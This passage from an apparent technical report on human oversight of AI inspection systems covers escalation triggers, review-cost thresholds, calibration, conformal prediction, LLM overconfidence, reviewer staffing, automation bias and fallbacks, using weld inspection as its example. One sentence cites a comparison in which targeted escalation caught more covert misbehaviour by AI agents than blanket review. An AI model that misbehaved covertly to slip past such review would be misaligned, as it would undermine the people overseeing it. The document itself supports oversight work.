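An agent also needs conditions for giving up. Arora and colleagues list a maximum number of attempts, a deadline and a level of uncertainty. Without any of these, the booking agent might keep trying all night to book a workshop that has closed. The gate also needs a person with authority over the decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises writing down what that person must establish before accepting. For the software update, this might include 48 hours without new faults in the vans that already have it.

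### Triggers within a mode

The AI can pass most welds in act-alone mode. A trigger picks out the ones it shouldn't judge alone, but each kind of trigger misses certain problems.

| Trigger | Example at the weld station | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Any resistance drop at a seat-belt anchor | Cases that engineers foresaw | Problems that nobody thought of |
| Model uncertainty | A score between a clear pass and a clear fail | Ambiguous cases | Confident mistakes |
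| Unfamiliar input | A curve unlike any in the training data | New materials, broken sensors, new kinds of defect | Mistakes on familiar-looking welds |
| Disagreement | The curve model passes a weld and a camera model fails it | Errors that only one model makes | Errors that both models share |
| Signs of drift | Average resistance falls over several shifts | Gradual changes that affect many welds | A single bad weld, or a sudden change before enough data arrives |

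Fixed rules are the only trigger here that engineers can write without statistics, and engineers can test each rule before launch, so fixed rules suit the most severe cases. But they don't account for how likely an error is, so a broad rule can leave an inspector spending the day checking good welds.

A badly chosen uncertainty threshold can do the same. *RobustDefect-LLM*, which classifies surface defects, sent every prediction with a confidence below 0.90 to a reviewer, which meant reviewing 237 of 270 test samples (88%). The classifier had made only two errors, both among the 14 samples with a confidence below 0.60. A threshold of 0.60 would have sent only those 14 samples to a reviewer, although a threshold chosen after seeing the results needs to be confirmed on new data.

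A model can learn to flag unfamiliar inputs from examples of good parts alone. The shaver inspection system in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* includes a detector trained only on 50 images of good parts. It flags whatever deviates from them, including harmless changes such as a new surface finish. The same study shows why a low uncertainty figure needs careful interpretation. For one classifier, the estimated uncertainty due to gaps in what it had learned was zero on all 16 test images, while a group of five separately trained networks showed some. The researchers attribute the zero to that classifier's estimation method and the tiny test set.

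Two models can share an error, like the two temperature sensors in ISO's example. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to predict whether coding agents would complete 100 programming tasks. Before any code existed, the three models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the researchers showed the models finished code and told them to look for bugs, agreement fell to 44%, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct. Using models from three companies is evidently not enough to make their errors independent. At the weld station, an ultrasound probe should be a more useful check than a second model that reads the same resistance curve.

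Drift, unlike the other triggers, concerns the whole station. When the average curve has shifted, the plant should put every weld there in a stricter mode until somebody has checked the model. Inspectors also need to see some welds that no trigger has selected. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), on people who correct a model's image labels, warns that automation bias can lead reviewers to skip cases with low uncertainty. It suggests sending some of these cases for review from time to time and tracking how often people correct them. A rising correction rate would show that the model is making mistakes with high confidence, which the uncertainty trigger can't catch.

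### What a review is worth

Engineers can set the escalation threshold by comparing costs. Let p be the chance that the model has wrongly passed a weld, L the loss per error, h the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the plant pays c and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, which cost p(1 − h)L on average. The review is worthwhile when

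c + p(1 − h)L < pL,

which simplifies to

p × h × L > c.

The threshold is therefore c / (h × L).

Suppose a bad weld costs 400 euros if it gets through, a review costs 2 euros, and inspectors catch 80% of the bad welds they review. The threshold for review is then 2 / (0.8 × 400) = 0.00625, or a 0.625% chance that the weld is bad. At a 1% chance, the expected cost is 4 euros without a review and 2.80 euros with one, so the weld should go to an inspector. At 0.5%, the figures are 2 euros and 2.40 euros, so the weld should pass without a review.

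At this threshold, the model has to be about 99.4% sure before a weld can pass without a person checking it, so the common choice of 90% would be far too lax. For a bracket where an error costs only 20 euros, the same formula gives a threshold of 12.5%, which means the model has to be 87.5% sure, so 90% would be roughly right.

The threshold also determines the workload. Say the line produces 10,000 welds a day and 6% of them exceed it. At 90 seconds each, those 600 reviews take 15 hours, which is almost all of two inspectors' eight-hour shifts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a percentage is not an operating policy without the expected number of human cases. If the plant has one inspector who can manage 300 reviews, it should choose the 300 welds with the highest p × h × L rather than the first 300 to arrive. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) lets the cost of a review vary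 with the state of the queue.

Engineers also need evidence that p is as low as the model's score implies. If n checked welds contain no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so it takes about 480 error-free checks to support a rate below 0.625%. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, all 33 predictions that skipped review were correct, but with so few cases the true error rate could still be as high as 10.6%.

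### What the cost rule leaves out

Reviewers also make mistakes in the other direction. If an inspector wrongly rejects a share f of good welds and each false reject costs R, the condition becomes

p × h × L > c + (1 − p) × f × R.

With a false-reject rate of 1% and 60 euros of unnecessary rework, the threshold in the example rises from 0.625% to about 0.81%. The model can also reject good welds. That error has its own probability and usually a smaller loss, so engineers should calculate a separate threshold for welds the model rejects.

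The share of errors that inspectors catch also varies from weld to weld, and it falls when they are tired. A curve that is hard for the model to classify may be hard for an inspector too. If inspectors catch only 20% of errors among the most ambiguous welds, the threshold for those welds is 2.5%, and a better test would probably help more than human review.

Errors also come in groups. One worn electrode can spoil hundreds of welds, and the inspector who finds the first bad one may prevent the rest. The formula counts only the weld under review, so it undervalues early checks. It also leaves out delay, unless c includes the cost of a car body waiting in the side bay.

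Some harms do not belong in the formula. A weak weld at a seat-belt anchor could kill a passenger who had no say in how much the plant spends on inspection. A fixed rule that sends every such weld to an independent test is easier to defend than entering a very large loss in the formula, and the cost rule can then divide the remaining inspection time among the other welds. If the loss were set at 1 million euros, for example, the threshold would be 0.00025%. The decision would then depend on a probability that the plant can hardly measure, because engineers would need about 1.2 million error-free checks to show that a weld fell below the threshold.

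### Chow's reject option

The cost rule is a variant of a much older result in selective prediction. In work from 1957 and 1970, Chow assigned a fixed penalty to a classifier's refusal to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the best strategy, which is to give the answer with the lowest expected loss if that loss is below the penalty, and to refuse if it is above.

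With two classes, a loss of 1 for any error and a loss of 0.2 for refusing, the classifier labels a weld "good" when the probability that it is good is above 80%, labels it "bad" when that probability is below 20%, and refuses in between. Chow's rule assigns refusal a fixed loss, regardless of who then handles the case. In the weld example, it would put the threshold at 2/400, or 0.5%. Accounting for the inspector's imperfection raises the threshold to 0.625%.

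Chow's rule guarantees the lowest expected cost if the probabilities are correct. A trained model only estimates them, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, considers the rule inappropriate for estimated scores. However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that a classifier doesn't need to estimate the exact probability, only to determine whether it is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, for example, a case is handled the same way whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

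### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the welds it gives a 1% chance of being bad, about 1% should be bad. Engineers can correct a badly calibrated model by collecting cases with known outcomes and fitting a curve that converts the model's scores into realistic probabilities.

The result holds for groups of welds with the same score, and only while new welds resemble those used to fit the curve. When electrodes wear or a supplier changes the steel, engineers have to refit the curve. Even without such changes, scores near a 0.625% threshold are hard to check because so few of those welds are bad.

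Calibration also doesn't make a model good at telling bad welds from good ones. If 0.1% of welds are bad, a model that gives every weld a 0.1% chance of being bad is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which to inspect. Researchers measure this ability with a statistic called AUROC. For confidence scores, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't change AUROC (*Last Step Matters*, 2026).

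### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones. At the weld station, the set could be "good", "bad" or both, and a weld with both labels would go to an inspector. Engineers build the sets as follows:

1. They set aside n welds with known outcomes that the model didn't see in training.
2. For each one, they compute a score for how badly the true label fits the model's prediction.
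3. They choose a tolerated miss rate α and sort the scores. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 welds and a miss rate of 1%, it is the 990th smallest.
4. For a new weld, the set includes every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

The set then contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α. This holds for any model, although a poor one will produce many sets with both labels. The calibration welds and the new weld must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Drift violates this condition. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used data from the COVID-19 pandemic and aimed for 90% coverage. Coverage was near that target in validation but ranged from 12% to 100% on later data. The guarantee can fail even if the inputs don't change. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions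 for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that it also fails when the mix of labels shifts, which could happen at a plant if a bad batch of steel made defects more common.

Even without drift, the guarantee is a problem for inspection because it holds only on average. If one weld in 1,000 is bad, the sets could leave out the true label for every bad weld and still include it for 99.9% of all welds. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a similar failure, where a method reaches 90% coverage on familiar cases while systematically missing unfamiliar ones.

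Engineers could calibrate good and bad welds separately, but a 1% miss rate for bad welds requires at least 99 known bad ones, which a good line may take a long time to produce. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé, 2026), a paper with co-authors at the tyre maker Michelin, offers a compromise for image analysis. Its method limits the average of the groups' error rates, which gives rare defects more weight than their frequency would. It doesn't limit each group's error rate, and it was highly conservative in the paper's tests.

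### Learning to defer

Chow's rule depends only on how sure the model is, while learning to defer also takes into account how good the person is. The system learns from past cases that record the model's input, the expert's answer and the correct answer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) explains that the best policy is to defer when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's. If the model is 70% sure about a faint mark in the paint and inspectors get such marks right 60% of the time, the system keeps the case.

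Under this policy, the model and expert together make the fewest errors, as long as the expert performs as in the training records, but people's performance varies more than that. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Mou's team therefore gave their system a running record of whether the expert's recent answers were correct. This system beat ordinary learning to defer on three tasks, but the experts were simulated. A real plant could also measure an inspector's accuracy only on the welds it sends to that inspector, and often only after a later test.

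The basic method minimises errors without weighing the losses they cause. A plant would have to add the losses from false passes and false rejects to the method before using it on welds, and it would need new records whenever the inspection team changed.

### How far to trust a language model's stated confidence

Engineers who use a language model to draft code or a hazard analysis often have no access to its internal probabilities, so they ask it to state how confident it is. In most tests the stated confidence is too high to use as a probability, but it often helps to rank answers.

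Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including leading ones from 2025, in the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. On the hardest questions about how long a person would live, confidence was 34.2% and accuracy was 9.6%, while on easy tests the models were underconfident. This complicates escalation, because the models are most overconfident on the cases where a reviewer is most useful.

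The coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues is closer to vehicle engineering. After reviewing finished code, the models estimated its chance of success at 61% to 77% on average, but only 22% to 35% of the tasks had succeeded. Their confidence was barely useful for telling working code from failing code (AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance). Prompting the models to look for bugs improved calibration, but with OpenAI's model it lowered confidence about equally for working and failing code, so an ordinary statistical correction would have worked better.

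In a harder test, the gap between predicted and actual success was even larger, but confidence was a better guide to which problems the model would solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it expected to solve. On the 87 problems that qualified, it gave itself an average chance of 61.7% and solved 10.3%. The AUROC was 0.714. It solved 23.5% of the 17 problems it was most confident about and 7.1% of the rest. The model picked only problems it rated at 50% or more, so the result doesn't show how it behaves when it expects to fail.

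Calibration varies so much between models that a confidence threshold tuned for one is unsafe for another. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, and five scored worse than a guesser who picks answers at random and always states 25% confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found all eight of its models overconfident on a test with images, by 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by up to 59.6 points for others. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could name a text's author. Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident, with an average confidence of 17.5% and an accuracy of 27%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence and was right 5% of the time.

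Reading charts is a routine part of engineering work. In a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average stated confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini 84.3%. A rule that escalates answers with a stated confidence below 95% would treat the two models much the same.

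*Last Step Matters* found that confidence stated halfway through a long task predicts failure much less well than confidence stated at the end. Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall as coding agents worked, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. An engineer therefore can't rely on a model's falling confidence to identify a task that will fail and stop it early.

The most direct test of escalation comes from healthcare. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) tuned a policy that used only stated confidence, and the policy changed no decisions for any of the five models. Average confidence was between 83% and 95% and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. Adding stated confidence to signals about the state of the workflow did not improve their performance. The models were fairly small, so larger ones might do better, but the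 result favours fixed rules as the first escalation trigger for a drafting tool.

A model's stated confidence can still help engineers decide where to look for errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* uses it only to sort answers into groups, then has people review a sample from each. An engineering office could do this with AI-drafted requirements checks. If engineers reviewed 50 checks from the group marked "95% or more" and found three errors, they would estimate that group's error rate, p, at 6%, regardless of the model's stated confidence. They would have to measure p again after each change of model.

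## Making sure a person can respond: staffing, time and attention

The cost rule for escalation assumes that a reviewer is free whenever a case arrives. In practice, cases arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others. A plant therefore needs enough reviewers to answer in time, and they need to be alert and skilled enough for their answers to justify the delay.

### How long a request waits

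Suppose an inspection office serves several production lines and receives 60 requests an hour. Each takes two minutes on average, so one inspector can handle 30 an hour. Two inspectors could handle 60 in theory, but they would have no spare time to catch up after a busy spell, so the queue would tend to keep growing.

The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives the waiting times for larger teams. It assumes that requests arrive independently of one another and that many reviews are short while a few are long. Let m be the number of inspectors and a the workload, meaning the number of inspectors that the requests would keep busy on average. Here a is 2. The chance that a request has to wait is

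P = B / (S + B),

where B = (aᵐ / m!) × m / (m − a), and S is the sum 1 + a + a²/2! + … up to aᵐ⁻¹/(m − 1)!.

With four inspectors, B is 1.33 and S is 6.33, so P is 1.33/7.67, or about 17%. The average wait is P divided by the spare capacity. Four inspectors can finish 120 requests an hour, which is 60 more than arrive, so the spare capacity is one request a minute. The average wait is 0.17 minutes, or about 10 seconds.

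| Inspectors | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Average wait | Requests that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | The queue keeps growing | No stable value | No stable value |
| 3 | 67% | 44% | 53 seconds | 27% |
| 4 | 50% | 17% | 10 seconds | 6% |
| 5 | 40% | 6% | 2 seconds | 1% |

Four inspectors will be idle half the time, and that spare capacity keeps the wait short. If each request needs an answer within five minutes, they will still miss the deadline for about one request in ten. Even with unlimited staff, 8% would be late because some reviews take longer than five minutes. The timeout default will therefore apply to some requests even on an ordinary day.

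*SARC* (2026), a proposed control framework for AI agents, compares the average wait for a response with the time in which somebody can still undo the action. If the wait is longer, the designers have to add staff, escalate fewer cases, forbid the action or have the system refuse it. This test is lenient because it uses the average. With four inspectors, the average wait is well under a one-minute limit, yet 6% of requests wait longer than a minute before anyone looks at them. *SARC* also requires the system to refuse an action when nobody can respond in time. This suits a car body waiting for release, but a driverless car that isn't allowed to move could keep blocking a road.

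### When one event causes many requests

The Erlang formula fails when requests share a cause. A bad batch of steel can produce doubtful welds on every line at once, and a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 caused many driverless taxis to send help requests at the same time.

Suppose such an event raises demand to 240 requests an hour. The four inspectors still finish 120, so the backlog grows by 120 an hour. After 30 minutes, 60 requests are waiting and a new one will wait about 30 minutes. If demand then returns to normal, the inspectors can reduce the backlog by only 60 requests an hour, so they need another hour to clear it.

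Ten inspectors would keep the average wait to about 25 seconds during the surge, but they would be busy only 20% of the time on a normal day. Few plants would pay for that. Training people in other jobs to help is cheaper. The software can also group requests that seem to have the same cause, so one inspector can hold every car body with steel from the bad batch. Grouping saves a lot of time, but a wrong decision then affects the whole group.

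Sending every case to a person does not make the system safer if the number of reviewers stays the same, because each case gets less attention. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 comparison in which targeted escalation raised the detection rate for covert misbehaviour by about 15 percent over blanket review. This is one result at one setting, so the gain may be different in other work.

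### A threshold that rises with the queue

A plant could also adjust the escalation threshold as the queue changes. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out the best way to do this.

In the model, tasks arrive at random, and the software gives each one a risk score between 0 and 1. The software can either handle the task alone, at an expected cost that rises with the score, or send it to a team of reviewers for a fixed fee. Each task in the reviewers' queue adds a delay cost. The software's reliability also switches at random between a normal state and one or more states of drift, when the same score means a higher expected cost.

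The best policy is to escalate a task when

expected cost of automating it ≥ review fee + future cost of one more task in the queue.

Wang and Rachev prove that the last term never falls as the queue gets longer, so the threshold can only stay the same or rise. In the weld example, the threshold was 0.625%. If a backlog adds a delay cost of 6 euros to each 2-euro review, the threshold rises to 8 / (0.8 × 400), or 2.5%. A weld with a 1% chance of being bad would then pass unchecked, although it would have gone to an inspector without the backlog.

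Drift has two opposing effects on the review threshold. Errors do more harm, which lowers it, but more cases will need review while the drift lasts, which makes reviewers' time more valuable and raises it. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold does not rise during drift if the first effect always outweighs the second. A manager can't check this condition without solving the model. In the paper's own simulation, a task with zero risk carries the same loss in both states, so the condition would hold only if drift never made reviewers' time more valuable, which seems unlikely. The simulated threshold still falls during drift, so the result may hold even when the condition doesn't.

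The model also has a capacity limit. If a company caps the risk that the software may take alone, every task above the cap must go to a person, which creates a minimum workload in each state. If the long-run average of this workload exceeds what the reviewers can finish, no policy can both respect the cap and stop the queue from growing indefinitely. The company then needs more reviewers or fewer tasks.

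Suppose the minimum workload in the inspection office is 60 requests an hour normally and 240 during drift. If drift occurs 20% of the time, the average is 96, which is below the capacity of 120. If it occurs more than a third of the time, the average exceeds 120 and no threshold will help. Even when the average is within capacity, a half-hour spell of drift produces half-hour waits, which can be too long.

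Wang and Rachev also simulated a content moderation service, where their adaptive policy cost 55% less than a fixed threshold. Most of the saving came from reacting to the queue, since a policy that ignored drift cost only about 4% more than the best one. However, it made severe errors more often (4.65% against 2.54%).

The comparison with the fixed threshold is doubtful. The paper attributes massive queues to that policy, but its results show an average of only 0.22 tasks with the reviewers, so the policy must have sent them very little. A rough calculation from the paper's parameters suggests that a fixed threshold of about 0.31 would have cost 24 per minute, less than the 26 reported for the best policy. The paper also lists the capacity of five reviewers as 7.5 tasks a minute, but at 1.2 tasks a minute each it should be 6. These problems don't affect the proofs, but managers shouldn't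 expect a 55% saving.

### Slowing the intake

Letting the software take more risk when staff are busy is reasonable if errors cost only money and the company bears the loss, as with a scratched trim panel. Applied to seat-belt anchors, the same rule would make a passenger's safety depend on how busy the inspectors were on the day the car was built. A default that releases unchecked car bodies after a timeout has the same effect, and it is easier to overlook because nobody has to change a threshold.

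Where an error could injure someone, the plant should keep the threshold fixed and reduce the number of cases instead. Wang and Rachev's risk limit does not rise with the backlog, and they recommend turning tasks away at the source when capacity runs out. A factory can do this more easily than a hospital because it controls how fast work arrives. If the lines run at half speed during the surge, the 240 requests an hour fall to 120 and the backlog stops growing. At a quarter of normal speed, the backlog shrinks by 60 requests an hour.

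A holding area gives the plant only a little time before it has to slow down. If each request holds one part and the backlog grows by 120 an hour, 20 spaces fill up in ten minutes. Engineers should therefore decide in advance when to slow the lines, for example by having them slow automatically once the oldest request has waited five minutes. Otherwise, a supervisor has to choose between production targets and inspection during the surge. A fleet operator can send out fewer vehicles, but requests from those already on the road will still need answers.

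### What a handover should contain

Inspectors spend part of the two minutes per review working out what the request means. If a clearer message cut the average review to 90 seconds, the share of requests that wait would fall from 17% to 7% with the same four inspectors. The message below is an invented example for a doubtful weld.

| Part of the handover | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
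| Question | Is this weld on the left seat-belt anchor sound enough to release? | The inspector checks the wrong thing |
| Evidence | The resistance curve beside a normal one, with the unusual part marked | The inspector relies on the score |
| Options | Release the body, test the weld with ultrasound, or hold the body | The inspector sees a problem but not what to do about it |
| Deadline | Four minutes, when the body reaches the next station | The answer comes after trim has covered the joint |
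| Timeout default | The body goes to the side bay | The inspector wrongly assumes that the line will wait |
| Authority to refuse | The inspector can hold the body without a supervisor's agreement | The inspector releases it to avoid an argument |

A person may have the authority to override a system but be penalized for using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not harm a person's career when a throughput metric is used. If a plant rates inspectors by the number of vehicle bodies they release, it discourages them from holding any. Inspectors also need to be able to answer that the evidence is insufficient, and the body should then go for a test.

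Workers can check an AI's judgment much more accurately when they see where a defect might be. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on this at a Siemens electronics factory. Workers each inspected 200 product images, 9,600 in total. All of them saw the AI's quality score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of the suspected defect. Workers with the heat map found 93.0% of defects, compared with 82.0% for those without it. They also overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong calls, compared with 86.4%, and took no longer.

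The AI alone found 92.9% of the defects. Workers who saw only its score found fewer, and those with the heat map matched the AI.

Heat maps don't always help people catch the AI's errors. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the test with radiologists and chest X-rays, heat maps raised overall accuracy, but the radiologists overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong calls with them, against 57.7% without. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) also reports that explanations helped when the AI was right but had no effect or did harm when it was wrong. A plant should test its own display with wrong AI calls before relying on it.

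The wording of a handover can also affect the decision. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients with breathing failure, which had three possible causes. On the difficult judgements, 62% of treatment decisions were correct without AI and 50% with wrong AI advice. When the system withheld the wrong advice and showed a message saying it deferred to the clinician, 55% were correct.

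The deferral message reduced the harm but changed the kind of mistake. Clinicians failed to give a needed treatment in 42% of cases, compared with 31% without AI. When the AI gave no result for a condition, they may have taken this as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that they knew it was not. The increase was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference. Someone at the weld station could similarly read "no result" as "no defect". A message such as "not checked, test needed" would probably be safer.

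### Limiting the number of alerts

Process plants learned about overloaded operators from serious accidents. Staff at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion there, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE. *Too Much Information*, by the control-system maker Yokogawa, quotes the investigation report's finding that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes, or one every 2.3 seconds.

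Under HSE's principles, every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. An alert that needs no response belongs in a log. The international alarm standard, IEC (2022), includes a clause on allowable response time. The fourth edition of EEMUA 191, the main industry guide, added material on remote sites, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024).

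IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects numerical targets from these documents. In steady operation, an operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes, because it takes about that long to assess the problem, act and see the process recover. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood, and floods should take up less than 1% of the time. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If most alarms are urgent, priorities no longer help operators decide what to do first.

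Plants work towards these targets through alarm rationalisation, in which a team reviews each alarm and records why it exists. The team often starts with the few alarms that repeat most. Operators can also shelve a nuisance alarm, which silences it for a limited time.

In the inspection office, 60 requests an hour among four people is 2.5 per person every ten minutes, which the IChemE Safety Centre would rate as poor. But the centre says that other industries need to adjust its figures, and a weld review takes two minutes, with no chemical process to watch afterwards. A car plant can directly adopt the practice of measuring the load on each person and recording the worst ten minutes as well as the average. During the surge, each inspector would receive ten requests every ten minutes, which is about the point at which a flood begins.

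British guidance also limits how much credit a plant can take for a person's response. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, written for sites such as chemical plants, treats an alarm and the operator's response as a low-integrity safety function if together they reduce risk by a factor of ten or less. Anything above that has to meet the stricter rules for safety instrumented systems. An inspector who catches 80% of bad welds reduces the number that get through by a factor of five. Catching 95% would reduce it by a factor of 20, so a car plant that claims this should have strong evidence.

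### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias can be severe even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A real AI product in routine use would probably be wrong less often.

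The effect varies widely across studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to take care. The Siemens workers, who overruled most wrong calls, fit this pattern, but the radiologists do not. A plant therefore has to measure how often its own inspectors reject wrong advice.

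One reason people fail to correct AI errors is the effort it takes, which designers can control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked data labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work. If an inspector can pass a weld with one click but has to fill in a form to hold it, the software encourages passing. Passing and holding should take about the same effort, and the inspector can add the details of a hold later.

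Warnings have a weaker effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a task in which people classified images of cells and the AI was consistently wrong about one type. People misclassified 4% of that type without AI, 35% with AI, and 32% with AI and a warning that it could be wrong. In a second phase, the warned group made fewer of these errors (15% against 24%).

Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's may help. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after they saw AI feedback. Wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points. The loss is much smaller than in the mammogram study, but the tasks differ too much to attribute this to people judging first. Engineers who read an AI-drafted hazard analysis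 before thinking of hazards themselves face a related risk, anchoring.

### Missing rare defects

Inspectors also miss defects without misleading AI output, especially when defects are rare. Wolfe and colleagues, as cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the real rate in cancer screening and airport baggage checks is well below 1%. Handling the object does not solve the problem. In *No stone unturned*, people who turned virtual cubes to look for a mark also missed a larger share of marks when they were rare, although they didn't give up sooner.

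Inattention may explain much of this. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter in 1,420 images and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about the task. The letter appeared in 10% of the images for one group and 50% for the other. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the 10% group. Shorter inspection periods might therefore help, but Dewis and colleagues did not test them.

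*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several plausible remedies that failed to remove the low-prevalence effect, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of an image a person had not looked at. Adding a second inspector has had mixed results.

Becker and colleagues had more success by adding images known to contain a target, followed by feedback. In an experiment with 32 students, they added 50 of these to 150 ordinary images, and the students found 75.6% of the targets in the ordinary images, up from 68.0%. But in a separate experiment, the method did not improve detection of a type of target that never appeared in the added images. So if all the test welds are cracked, they may not help inspectors notice welds that are too small. The method also added a third to the number of images, which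 matters in an office already short of time.

Escalation makes defects less rare for the inspector. One weld in 1,000 might be bad overall, but one in 50 among those escalated. Lowering the threshold sends inspectors more good welds, which may make them less likely to notice the bad ones, so the plant should remeasure the detection rate whenever the threshold changes. If that rate dropped from 80% to 70% in the weld example, the threshold would rise from 0.625% to about 0.71%.

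### Keeping the skill to take over

People may also get worse at a job that the AI usually does. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the rate at which endoscopists found growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced it. The study compared results before and after the introduction, so other changes may account for part of the drop.

In a factory, lost skills matter most during an outage. If the weld model fails, the plant can return to ultrasound sampling only if the inspectors can still do it well. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of AI risks at work, warns that workers who have lost skills may be unprepared to step in when the AI fails.

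New staff, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes this "never-skilling" from the loss of an existing skill, and from learning a task wrongly by copying the AI's errors. An inspector who joins after the model is installed and sees only escalated welds might never learn what ordinary variation looks like. At Ford, veteran engineers could return with experience from before the AI tools, but a plant cannot count on having such people in 20 years.

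The obvious remedy is regular practice without the AI, though there is little evidence on how much is enough. If each of the four inspectors practised for four hours a month, the plant would have to include 16 hours a month in its staffing plan. For driverless fleets, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) gives guidance on training, qualifying and assessing remote assistants. Inspectors could have a similar qualification, with a periodic test on welds for which the model's score is hidden.

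## Designing the fallback for a missing or untrustworthy system

Skilled inspectors can take over from a failed weld model only if the plant has prepared a way to work without it. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) treats fallback as a way of operating that must be designed in advance. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published by the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners, addresses critical infrastructure, but much of it suits a car plant. It recommends that every AI-enabled process have a way to return to conventional automation or manual work, and a performance threshold for doing so. It also advises buyers to ask whether a product works without a constant internet connection, and to keep control over switching off its AI features.

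### Six options, from most function to least

The durations in this table are rough estimates for a car plant.

| Fallback | When to use it | What must be ready | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second independent model | The main model misses its deadline or fails a check | A validated model with its own sensor, server and power | Days, until the main model works again |
| Simpler rule-based method | No model is trustworthy | Tested limits, and reviewers for the extra false alarms | Until the review queue outgrows the staff |
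| Last approved result | An earlier result still fits the situation | A local copy with an expiry time | Until it expires |
| Reduced speed or scope | The remaining checks can handle only part of the work | Preset speeds and a list of work that may continue | Hours to days, depending on the lost output |
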